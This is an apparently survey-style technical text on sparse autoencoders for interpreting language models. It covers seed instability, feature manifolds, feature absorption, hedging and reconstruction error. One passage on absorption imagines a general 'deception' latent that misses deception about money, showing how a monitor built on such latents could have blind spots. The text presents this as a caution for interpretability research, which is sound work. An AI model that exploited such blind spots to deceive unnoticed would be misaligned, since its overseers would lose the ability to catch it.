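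Their first method, SAE stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures how the reconstruction error changes. This is possible because an SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its active latents. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

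There are far too many combinations of latents to test them all, so Leask and colleagues compared each latent in the larger SAE with the most similar direction in the smaller one. If the cosine similarity was below 0.7, they called the latent novel, and otherwise a reconstruction latent. This rule predicted fairly well whether adding the latent would help, but SAEs for Gemma 2 2B needed a threshold of 0.4.

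They could then turn a small SAE into a larger one in two stages. They first added the novel latents one by one. Next, they linked each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller SAE whose cosine similarity to it was above 0.7. These links divided the latents into groups. In each group, they replaced the smaller SAE's latents with the larger SAE's. They repeated this process to go from 768 latents to 12,288, and both stages reduced the error on average.

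The second-smallest SAE has 1,536 latents, 657 of which had no close match in the smallest. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to "make sure", and the most similar directions in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. When this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises only half as much.

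The novel latents show that small dictionaries are incomplete, as the hypothesis predicts. The error kept falling as the dictionaries grew, from 2.72 for the smallest to 1.14 for the largest, so there was no sign that even the largest was complete. The reconstruction latents are more of a problem for the idea of a single list of features. Some were similar to several latents in the smaller SAE at once, as "red square" would be to "red" and "square". In that example, both cosines are 0.71, just above the threshold.

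### Taking latents apart

If the latents of a large SAE are combinations, it should be possible to decompose them. Leask and colleagues did this with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of a model's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them on average to reconstruct each direction.

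One latent in the original dictionary responds to Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE rebuilt its direction from meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. It rebuilt a rugby latent from meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, references to Ireland, and words starting with R, among others.

To check whether such decompositions make sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 sampled latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar one from an ordinary SAE of about the same size and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did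 only slightly worse. Latents in a large dictionary can therefore be described, at least roughly, as combinations of latents in a small one.

This is good evidence against the idea that larger SAEs keep getting closer to indivisible units, but weaker evidence that the model itself has no Einstein feature. The meta-SAE's decompositions left 45% of the variance in the directions unexplained. An Einstein feature in the model could also share part of its direction with "scientist" and "German", because the model's computations about Einstein are similar to those about other German scientists. And to produce correct text about Einstein's discoveries, a model needs to distinguish him from Max Planck, another famous German physicist.

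### Same data, different seed

The seed is a number that determines an SAE's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the seed differed.

Paulo and Belrose compared the two SAEs by pairing their latents one-to-one, choosing the pairs that maximized the average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder's directions and once for the decoder's. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30%.

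They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levelled off above zero fitted the results better than one that fell to zero.

Unmatched latents tended to be harder to describe, but some had clear descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words, and their cosine similarity was only 0.10. A single SAE therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would have found.

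Larger SAEs overlapped less, although they would be expected to overlap more if they were converging on a complete list of features. Longer training and fewer active latents both increased the overlap. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the differences between SAEs, because longer training and fewer active latents make absorption worse but made the SAEs more alike.

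How often latents recur across training runs depends heavily on the type of SAE. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a close match in another GPT-2 dictionary of the same size. Their criterion was looser than Paulo and Belrose's, since it ignored the encoder and let several latents match the same one. But their SAEs also used a penalty on total activation, while Paulo and Belrose's main results came from TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents, and measured how often each latent reappeared in other runs, again using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7.

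| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Latents that reappear in at least 95% of runs | Latents that reappear in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activation | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |

The most stable SAE is also the least accurate, but accuracy doesn't fully determine stability. JumpReLU is nearly as accurate as TopK but has only about a third as many latents that almost never reappear. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for TopK SAEs from 10 million tokens to 10 billion, the share of such latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

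The latents that almost never reappear are active less than half as often as the stable ones. Their descriptions more often mention surface details, such as a particular string of letters within a word, while stable latents more often respond to phrases or groups of related meanings. Removing stable latents does more harm than removing unstable ones, and the difference in frequency doesn't explain this, because the harm was still greater when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one.

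They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few latents were stable across seeds, although many still had high automated description scores. Stability therefore distinguishes trained from untrained models, whereas average description scores largely did not in Heap and colleagues' comparison. This is some of the best evidence that the stable latents reflect something the model learned, though many latents in a single dictionary depend on the seed.

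A more recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that often fewer than half of the latents reappear under a different seed. It recommends reporting stability alongside reconstruction error, since a dictionary can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Making dictionaries agree

Song and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that consistency between runs should be a standard test for SAEs and that good training can achieve it. On their measure, which averages the similarity of paired latents, TopK SAEs scored about 0.80 on language models and 0.97 on artificial data when the dictionary had exactly as many latents as the data had features. An average of 0.80 could still include many poor matches. For example, three quarters of the latents could match at 0.95 and the rest at 0.35.

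Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among latents that remained in use, the share found with all three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also eliminated most of the latents, reducing their number from 16,384 to 1,699 in one setting. By those figures, the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller relative increase than the rise in their share.

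The surviving latents were also more useful for changing the model's behaviour. When Jedryszek and Crook added a latent's direction to the residual stream, the model's text moved towards the latent's described meaning in 13% of trials, compared with 6% for latents trained without the penalty. They suspect that most of the benefit came from a better dictionary size, but they did not train an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents to check.

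Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new dictionary was almost as accurate as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. However, the training also made some latents less stable, which suggests that unstable directions can help reconstruction.

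*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives the most detailed explanation of why SAEs are unstable. It proves that even two SAEs with identical dictionaries can activate different latents for the same input. For example, suppose the dictionary contains four directions in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the activation vector is (1.4, 1.4). This vector is 1.4 times the first direction plus 1.4 times the second, but it is also the sum of the other two. Both descriptions are exact and use two latents, so the objective of a TopK SAE that allows two active latents does not favour either. A penalty on total activation would favour the second description, since its activations add up to 2 instead of 2.8. This may be part of why SAEs with such a penalty are more stable.

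Nelson and colleagues prove that the active latents are nearly unique if latents that occur together have sufficiently distinct directions and certain other conditions hold. Their condition applies only to combinations that occur in the data, which makes it much easier to check than the classical conditions for compressed sensing. They also identify two faults in standard SAEs. Activations can't be negative, so a dictionary often uses two latents for opposite ends of one direction, and the encoder is too simple to find the best sparse combination. Their modified TopK SAE, which allows negative activations among other changes, was more stable and more accurate than the standard version.

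A small change to the method improves both stability and accuracy, which suggests that at least some of the instability comes from the method. But stability alone wouldn't prove that a dictionary contains the model's features. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, gives the same directions on every run, whether or not they correspond to features.

### Features that form curves

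Splitting and seed dependence could also arise because some features need more than the single direction assumed so far, and better training wouldn't change that. In some language models, for example, the days of the week seem to lie on a circle, with Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday. A circle needs two dimensions, and no point on it is a natural place to start or stop dividing it. Bricken and colleagues suggested in 2023 that such curved features, called feature manifolds, might explain why latents kept splitting as their dictionaries grew.

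Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle of radius 1. Four latents, one for each end of two axes, are enough to reconstruct every point. But a point halfway between two axes activates two latents at 0.71 each, a total of 1.41, while a latent pointing at it would need an activation of only 1. Averaged around the circle, the total is about 1.27 with four latents and approaches 1 as their number grows, so there is no correct number of latents for this circle. The SAEs reduced their loss by tiling the circle with dozens of latents, each active on a short arc.

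Tiling might also prevent SAEs from finding other features. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a matter of dividing N latents among features. If feature i occurs with probability pᵢ and gets nᵢ latents, the total loss is

L = Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ),

where Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the average loss on feature i when it is present. This assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy dimensions at right angles to each other. For an ordinary feature with one direction, the first latent removes most of the loss and further latents do nothing. The best strategy is then to give one latent to each of the N most common features, so doubling the dictionary doubles the number of features found.

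For a manifold, each new latent may reduce the loss a little more. Suppose that the loss on every feature falls as n^(−β), and that the i-th most common feature has a probability proportional to i^(−(1+α)). A small β means that tiling brings slow but lasting gains, and a large α means that features quickly become rare. If β is larger than α, the number of features found still grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

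N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times larger finds only about five times as many features. Even one very common manifold can take up most of a dictionary. In a simulation where every other feature was a single direction, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features and used the remaining latents to tile the manifold.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, and their own experiments give a reason for doubt. When they let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, as it would if a feature could be present more or less strongly, the SAEs stopped tiling and learned about two latents per dimension, one for each end of an axis. Tiling becomes harder because, with a simple encoder, a latent no longer picks out a particular arc. Suppose a latent is active when the vector extends more than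 0.9 in its direction. It responds to points within 26 degrees of that direction at radius 1 and within 63 degrees at radius 2, but it never responds at radius 0.5. Very fine tiling would also produce many latents with almost identical directions, but SAEs for Gemma 2 didn't contain large numbers of them.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence of coarser tiling. They found curves for days, years, colours and temperatures in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the model uses at least some of this structure.

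Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on the same layer. The SAEs spread each curve over more latents than it has dimensions, although in principle a small, fixed group with one latent per dimension could describe it. Many of the latents were active on only part of the curve and overlapped with others. On the curve for calendar years, some latents responded to the decade and others to the final digit, so these were active once every ten years. They argue that this also explains why the learned latents depend on the random seed, since many different sets of overlapping latents can describe the same curve equally well.

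Gerasimov and colleagues tested a similar explanation on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had directions spread through the whole space, and SAEs recovered them with almost every seed. The other 20 lay in one plane, and each reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The SAEs recovered the plane but divided it differently each time. In GPT-2, too, the unstable latents of different SAEs occupied much the same part of the space.

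However, that part of the space is large. By the measure Gerasimov and colleagues used, the unstable latents occupied about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. This is a much weaker restriction than confining them to a plane, and the researchers caution that some unstable latents may arise in other ways.

If the model does represent days as a circle, the idealized larger network has no natural number of neurons for them. Seven neurons could represent the days, but so could two numbers giving a position on the circle, and neither is obviously more faithful to the model. A single list of features might still exist if it could include curves and planes as well as directions. Including them would change the hypothesis, which gives every feature its own neuron, and would require different tools. Bhalla and colleagues recovered some curves by grouping latents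 according to which ones tend to be active together and which tend not to be, but they call this a workaround because the groups are only as good as the SAE's latents.

### A poor method or no single list

SAEs can fail even when a true list of features exists, as they did on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data when some features were much rarer than others. Missing features and unstable latents in a language model are therefore weak evidence that the model has no fixed list of features. This evidence is weaker still because changing the training method improves the results.

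No method has yet produced a list of features that stays the same as the dictionary grows and the seed changes. Rewarding sparsity creates an incentive to combine features, but the reward can't simply be removed, because sparsity also makes it possible to recover features from fewer dimensions than there are features. One remedy, the Matryoshka SAE, trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones to keep general latents from disappearing. Better training of ordinary SAEs wouldn't solve the problem for curved features, because these SAEs are built on the assumption that every feature is a single direction.

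Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, but doubt that larger SAEs will find them. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. No single size was best in their tests. When they used one latent to predict a property such as the language of a text, results depended on the dataset, and neither large nor small dictionaries were consistently better. When they tried to remove one concept without affecting others, larger dictionaries generally did worse, though not at every increase in size. They studied only two models and no dictionaries with millions of latents.

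Paulo and Belrose also regard an SAE as a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Such a division is enough for finding a latent for a known concept or changing a particular behaviour, but the safety argument that Elhage and colleagues had in mind needs a complete list.

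## Feature absorption and other effects of rewarding sparsity

Even if a model has a fixed list of features, an SAE may score better with a different dictionary. For coloured shapes, the sparser dictionary needed extra latents for the combinations. When one feature occurs only with another, an SAE can increase sparsity without extra latents.

### A latent with exceptions

Whenever the word "short" appears, a word that starts with S appears too, so "starts with S" is the parent feature and "short" is the child. Chanin and colleagues studied such pairs in Gemma-2-2B with a spelling task. They showed the model a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the residual stream at that word and looked for the SAE latent most similar to the probe. Most of their SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public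 collection, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

No SAE had latents that classified first letters as well as the probes did. One SAE for layer 3 shows why. Its latent 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it was about five times as active as latent 6510 usually is, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 usually does.

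Removing latent 1085, the "short" latent, greatly weakened the model's preference for the letter S. After Chanin and colleagues took the probe's direction out of the latent, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter from this latent, which had absorbed part of the more general feature.

To count such cases, they collected the words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the latents for that letter. They then estimated how much each active latent contributed to the model's answer. A word counted as absorbed if one latent contributed clearly more than any other and had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

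Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and their own SAEs for two other models. It was more common in SAEs with wider dictionaries or fewer active latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) later reported an absorption rate of 0.49 for a standard type of SAE with 65,536 latents, about 40 of them active at a time. The true rates are probably higher, since the original measure misses cases where several latents share the parent's direction or where the parent latent is only weakened.

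### Why the wrong dictionary is sparser

Let the parent have direction p and the child direction c, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. If each feature has strength 1 when present, the activation vector is p when the parent occurs alone and p + c when both occur. The correct dictionary has one latent for each direction. The alternative keeps the latent for p but replaces the one for c with one along p + c.

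| Activation vector | Correct dictionary: parent, child | Total activation | Alternative: parent, child | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| p + c | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, √2 | √2 |

As with the red square, both dictionaries reconstruct the vectors exactly, but the alternative is sparser when both features are present. A TopK SAE does not penalize total activation, but it can use the spare latent to reconstruct something else. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs too.

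A simple encoder can produce these activations. The parent latent takes the dot product of the activation vector with p − c instead of p, which gives 1 for p and 1 − 1 = 0 for p + c. The child latent takes the dot product with c and multiplies the result by √2. The parent latent therefore has the right decoder direction but does not activate when the child feature is present, while the child latent has the wrong decoder direction even though it activates in the right cases.

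Training can reach this solution in small steps. Suppose the parent latent measures along p − δc and the child latent points along c + δp, where δ grows from 0 to 1. Chanin and colleagues prove that the reconstruction stays exact for every δ while the penalty keeps falling. In their proof, the child's direction can become longer than 1, so the cost when both features are present falls from 2 to 1. If we keep its length at 1, the cost is

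1 − δ + √(1 + δ²),

which falls steadily from 2 to √2.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the child never occurs alone. For the same reason, the uniqueness theorem of Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, which requires examples of every combination of features, doesn't rule out absorption. Here two dictionaries of the same size fit all the data perfectly, and rewarding sparsity selects the wrong one.

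Absorption can occur even when the child feature doesn't depend completely on the parent. In a toy experiment where the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent stayed active when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

### What someone monitoring the parent latent would miss

Absorption is hard to notice because the examples that activate the parent latent are still correct. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for deception in general and another for deception about money. The general latent might activate on many kinds of deception and never on honest text, yet fail to activate whenever the deception is about money. A test on known cases would reveal the gap only if it included some about money. Switching off the general latent wouldn't remove deception from those cases either, because the specific latent supplies the general deception direction.

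The information is still in the model's activations. In the example above, projecting p + c onto p still gives 1, so a linear probe for the parent would work. But training a probe requires labelled examples, so a probe can't replace a dictionary in a search for dangers nobody has thought of.

In very large dictionaries, the general latent can disappear. In *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Noa Nabeshima describes dictionaries of different sizes for a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and women's names. In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent often did not activate on "Lily" and "Sue", which had latents of their own. In one with 25,000, the closest match activated only on variants of "she". Someone who looked only at that latent's activations would not learn that the model treats all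 these words as having something in common.

### Too few latents or too few active ones

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but causes a different error. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found in *Feature Hedging* (2025) that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features. Suppose an SAE has only one latent for the same parent and child, and the parent occurs alone in 30% of inputs and with the child in another 10%. A latent that points along p misses c whenever the child is present, so the average squared error is 0.1. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees towards c adds a small error when the parent is alone, but lowers the average error to about 0.07.

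This error, called hedging, comes from the reward for accurate reconstruction, not from the reward for sparsity. Correlations other than the one between a parent and a child feature can also cause it. For example, if two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one can acquire a negative amount of the other.

To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If the old latents contained parts of features that had no latent of their own, they should lose those parts once the new latents represented those features. The old latents did lose them, much more in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but hedging was still present at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. In a separate test, they added a single latent, which came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed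 most along the new latent's direction was one for "rel", the HTML attribute used to link to style sheets.

Even a wide enough dictionary can mix features if too few latents are active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 orthogonal features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with 11 active latents found the features exactly, but an SAE limited to 5 active latents learned mixtures of correlated features. The mixtures gave a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity, and here that comparison would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

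Better optimization wouldn't solve this problem. In a smaller experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution but allowed it slightly too few active latents, and training moved it away from that solution. Allowing too many does less damage. With 18 active latents on the larger dataset, many latents were still correct, while with 5 every latent was affected.

Nobody knows the right number of active latents for a language model, but in the toy data the latents' directions overlapped least when the number was right. In one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply below about 200 active latents. Small groups of latents also predicted known concepts best at roughly that number. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents. The overlap sometimes changes little over a wide range, so measuring it is better for ruling out numbers that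 are far too low than for finding the exact one.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to prevent absorption. In Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation vector on their own. So do the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536. Training minimises the sum of the errors,

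L = Σ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²,

where ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. A further term, left out here, helps to keep latents in use.

Suppose the parent latent belongs to the smallest dictionary and the child latent only to a larger one. When both features are present but the parent latent is inactive, the smallest dictionary outputs nothing, and its squared error is 2. If the parent latent has activation 1, only c is missing, and the error is 1. So absorption now increases one of the errors in the sum.

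With about 40 active latents, this reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05. Each first letter required one latent on average, compared with three in the standard SAE. But the Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. In the children's-story model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a latent for female words, and its activations had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the latent in the 300-latent dictionary. Nabeshima still noticed some apparent absorption, though less than in ordinary SAEs.

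Other reported gains are less certain. Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did much better on two tests of how well latents separate one concept from others. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) later concluded that researchers should not use either test to evaluate SAEs. When the tests removed 500 latents at a time, SAEs scored worse the longer they had trained. These findings don't affect the absorption result, which comes from a different measure that Chanin did not audit. However, the absorption result covers only first letters.

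Matryoshka SAEs also have more trouble with hedging, because the smallest dictionary inside them is a narrow SAE. Absorption subtracts some of the child feature from what the parent latent measures, while hedging adds some, so in their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two errors cancel by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. They don't expect any single weight to balance the errors for every feature in a language model.

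### Tests on larger synthetic datasets

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data that resemble language-model activations more closely than earlier toy data. The data contain 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are much more common than others, many are correlated, and 10,880 belong to trees in which a child feature can occur only with its parent. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because this is probably also true of SAEs trained on real models.

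Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best. At their best setting, their latents detected the matching features with an average F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no false alarms or missed cases. Linear probes trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained most of the information, but the SAEs did not fully separate it.

A more powerful encoder did not solve the problem. Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed their inputs more accurately than any other type tested, but their latents were poor. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance while recovering the features less well. They were apparently using accidental overlaps between directions to improve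 the reconstruction.

Matryoshka SAEs do not always have an advantage, and they were among the types that did badly in Korznikov and colleagues' test with rare features. Those features were independent, so there were no parent features for the nested dictionaries to protect. The data were also much closer to the compressed-sensing limit than the data in SynthSAEBench, which have 768 dimensions and a k ln(n/k) of about 210.

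### Latents and the larger network's neurons

In the idealized larger network, a neuron for "starts with S" would be active on every word that starts with S. Latent 6510 is inactive on some of them, so it can't be that neuron, even though nearly everything that activates it fits the description. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, which is strong evidence against assuming that latents are the larger network's neurons. Matryoshka training weakens this objection for general features but doesn't remove it, even on data built from known features.

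Absorption is much weaker evidence against the larger network itself. In the calculation with p and c, both features were real and had fixed directions, yet the SAE's training objective still favored the wrong dictionary. So if language models do have parent and child features, we should expect SAEs to show absorption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further, concluding from their benchmark that the bottleneck is SAEs, not the assumption that features are directions. But they built their data to satisfy that assumption, so the benchmark can't test whether it holds for language models.

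Some absorption might not be an error. Chanin and colleagues count it as a failure that latent 6510 doesn't activate on "short", because a probe trained on labels that people chose detects the letter S there. But the model might store "short" as one feature whose direction already includes what later layers need to spell it. A latent along p + c would then be correct. Nabeshima similarly questions whether an SAE trained on the toy models should be expected to learn the separate features. The activations can't show which dictionary is right, because both reproduce them exactly. Testing whether the model works out the first letter of "short" with the same weights that it uses for other words would be more informative.

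## What dictionaries fail to reconstruct

Both dictionaries for p and c reproduce the activation vectors exactly, but no SAE trained on a language model does. If h = Wx holds, the reconstruction error should shrink towards noise as dictionaries grow. Some of the error does shrink, but part of it hardly changes, and only some of the proposed explanations for the persistent part are compatible with the hypothesis.

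### Three measures of the error

The most direct measure is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h, and h̄ is the average activation vector. An SAE that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

This score doesn't depend on what the model does with its activations. To test that, researchers run the model with ĥ in place of h and record how much its loss rises, meaning its average error in predicting the next token. "Loss recovered" compares this rise with the damage from removing the activations altogether, usually by setting them to zero:

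(loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − original loss).

An SAE's scores for variance explained and loss recovered can differ widely. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page in a public catalogue of learned latents, gives both for an SAE with 16,384 latents in the middle of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE explains 75% of the variance. The model's loss is 2.94 normally, 3.05 with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activations, and 12.44 with the activations removed, so the loss recovered is 9.39/9.50, or 99%.

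The second score is high because the baseline is poor, a problem that Bricken and colleagues had already noted with their own percentages. Gemma has about 256,000 possible tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would have a loss of ln 256,000, or about 12.45. Removing the activations therefore leaves a model that predicts no better than uniform guessing. If a model that used only token frequencies had a loss of 7, it would "recover" 57% of the loss.

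With such a baseline, nearly every SAE scores close to the maximum. In one comparison in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a hundredfold increase in training data raised the loss recovered only from 0.995 to 0.997. Those SAEs also had well over 1,000 latents active at a time, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a truly sparse description would do.

Equivalent training compute gives a better sense of the size of the reconstruction error than the rise in loss does. It is the compute needed to train a model to the same loss as the original model with the sparse autoencoder inserted. Loss falls very slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss can correspond to a large drop in equivalent compute.

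Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00, no amount of training could bring it below 1.70, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining gap. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would then have a loss of 1.70 + 0.30/0.7, or about 2.13. If an SAE raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.13, it has cancelled the benefit of 90% of the training compute. Yet if replacing the activations with zeros gives a loss of 12, the loss recovered is still 98.7%. An SAE that cancelled the benefit of 99% of the compute would score 96.9%.

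### Estimates from 2024 and newer figures

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues proposed this measure in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They applied it to an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. With the SAE inserted, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered.

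In 2024, Lucius Bushnaq called this the best result he knew of, and guessed that most SAEs left a model with between 1% and 10% of its effective compute. He found the guess hard to check, because converting a loss into effective compute requires the losses of smaller models trained in the same way. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still used the GPT-4 figure to describe how much inserting an SAE degrades a model's performance.

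The makers of more recent SAE collections report the rise in loss directly, alongside the variance explained. The two measures often disagree. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with either 80 or 160 active latents. Using 160 barely changed the variance explained but generally gave a smaller rise in loss. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs on the residual stream of Google's Gemma 3 models raised the loss more than SAEs on the outputs of MLP or attention layers, although all three left a similar share of the variance unexplained. In Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, the SAEs on attention outputs did worst.

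Variance explained can also overstate how well an SAE reconstructs a model's activations. Many models write enormous values into a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few tokens. These "massive activations" can be almost independent of the text, and they cause attention to concentrate on the tokens that carry them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that massive activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction will score well even if it misses everything else.

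Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Only about 0.11% of the variance lies outside that direction, so the unexplained third is about 0.04% of the total. Across the models they measured, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction ranged from 12% to 33%. These SAEs were small, with four times as many latents as the stream has dimensions and 64 active at a time, so larger ones might leave less unexplained. They still did better than principal component analysis with 64 components, even when the components were chosen separately for each token.

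The effect on published scores depends on how researchers prepare the activations. For Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share of the variance is typically about twice as large outside the dominant direction as overall. For the original Gemma Scope, which includes the SAE in the Neuronpedia example, the two shares differ by only a few percent, so that SAE does miss about a quarter of the variance.

### Splitting the error in two

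*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines what the missing part consists of, mainly by using a linear function to predict an SAE's error vector from the activation vector h.

Predicting an SAE's error with a linear function of h can help distinguish missing features from inaccurate feature strengths. Suppose three features have directions at right angles and an SAE has latents for only two of them. Its error is the third feature's direction multiplied by that feature's strength. A dot product with h gives this strength exactly, so the error is a linear function of h. Now suppose the SAE has all three latents but subtracts 0.2 from each strength before applying the ReLU. A strength of 0.1 then gives an error of 0.1, and a strength of 1 gives an error of 0.2. No fixed multiple of the strength fits both, so a linear function can only partly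 predict this error.

Engels and colleagues applied the method to public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The linear function predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. A linear function of h predicted the error's squared length better, usually accounting for 70% to 95% of the variance. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

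In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the linear part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same for a fixed number of active latents. In some other layers the nonlinear part fell slightly, though those layers had fewer SAEs to compare.

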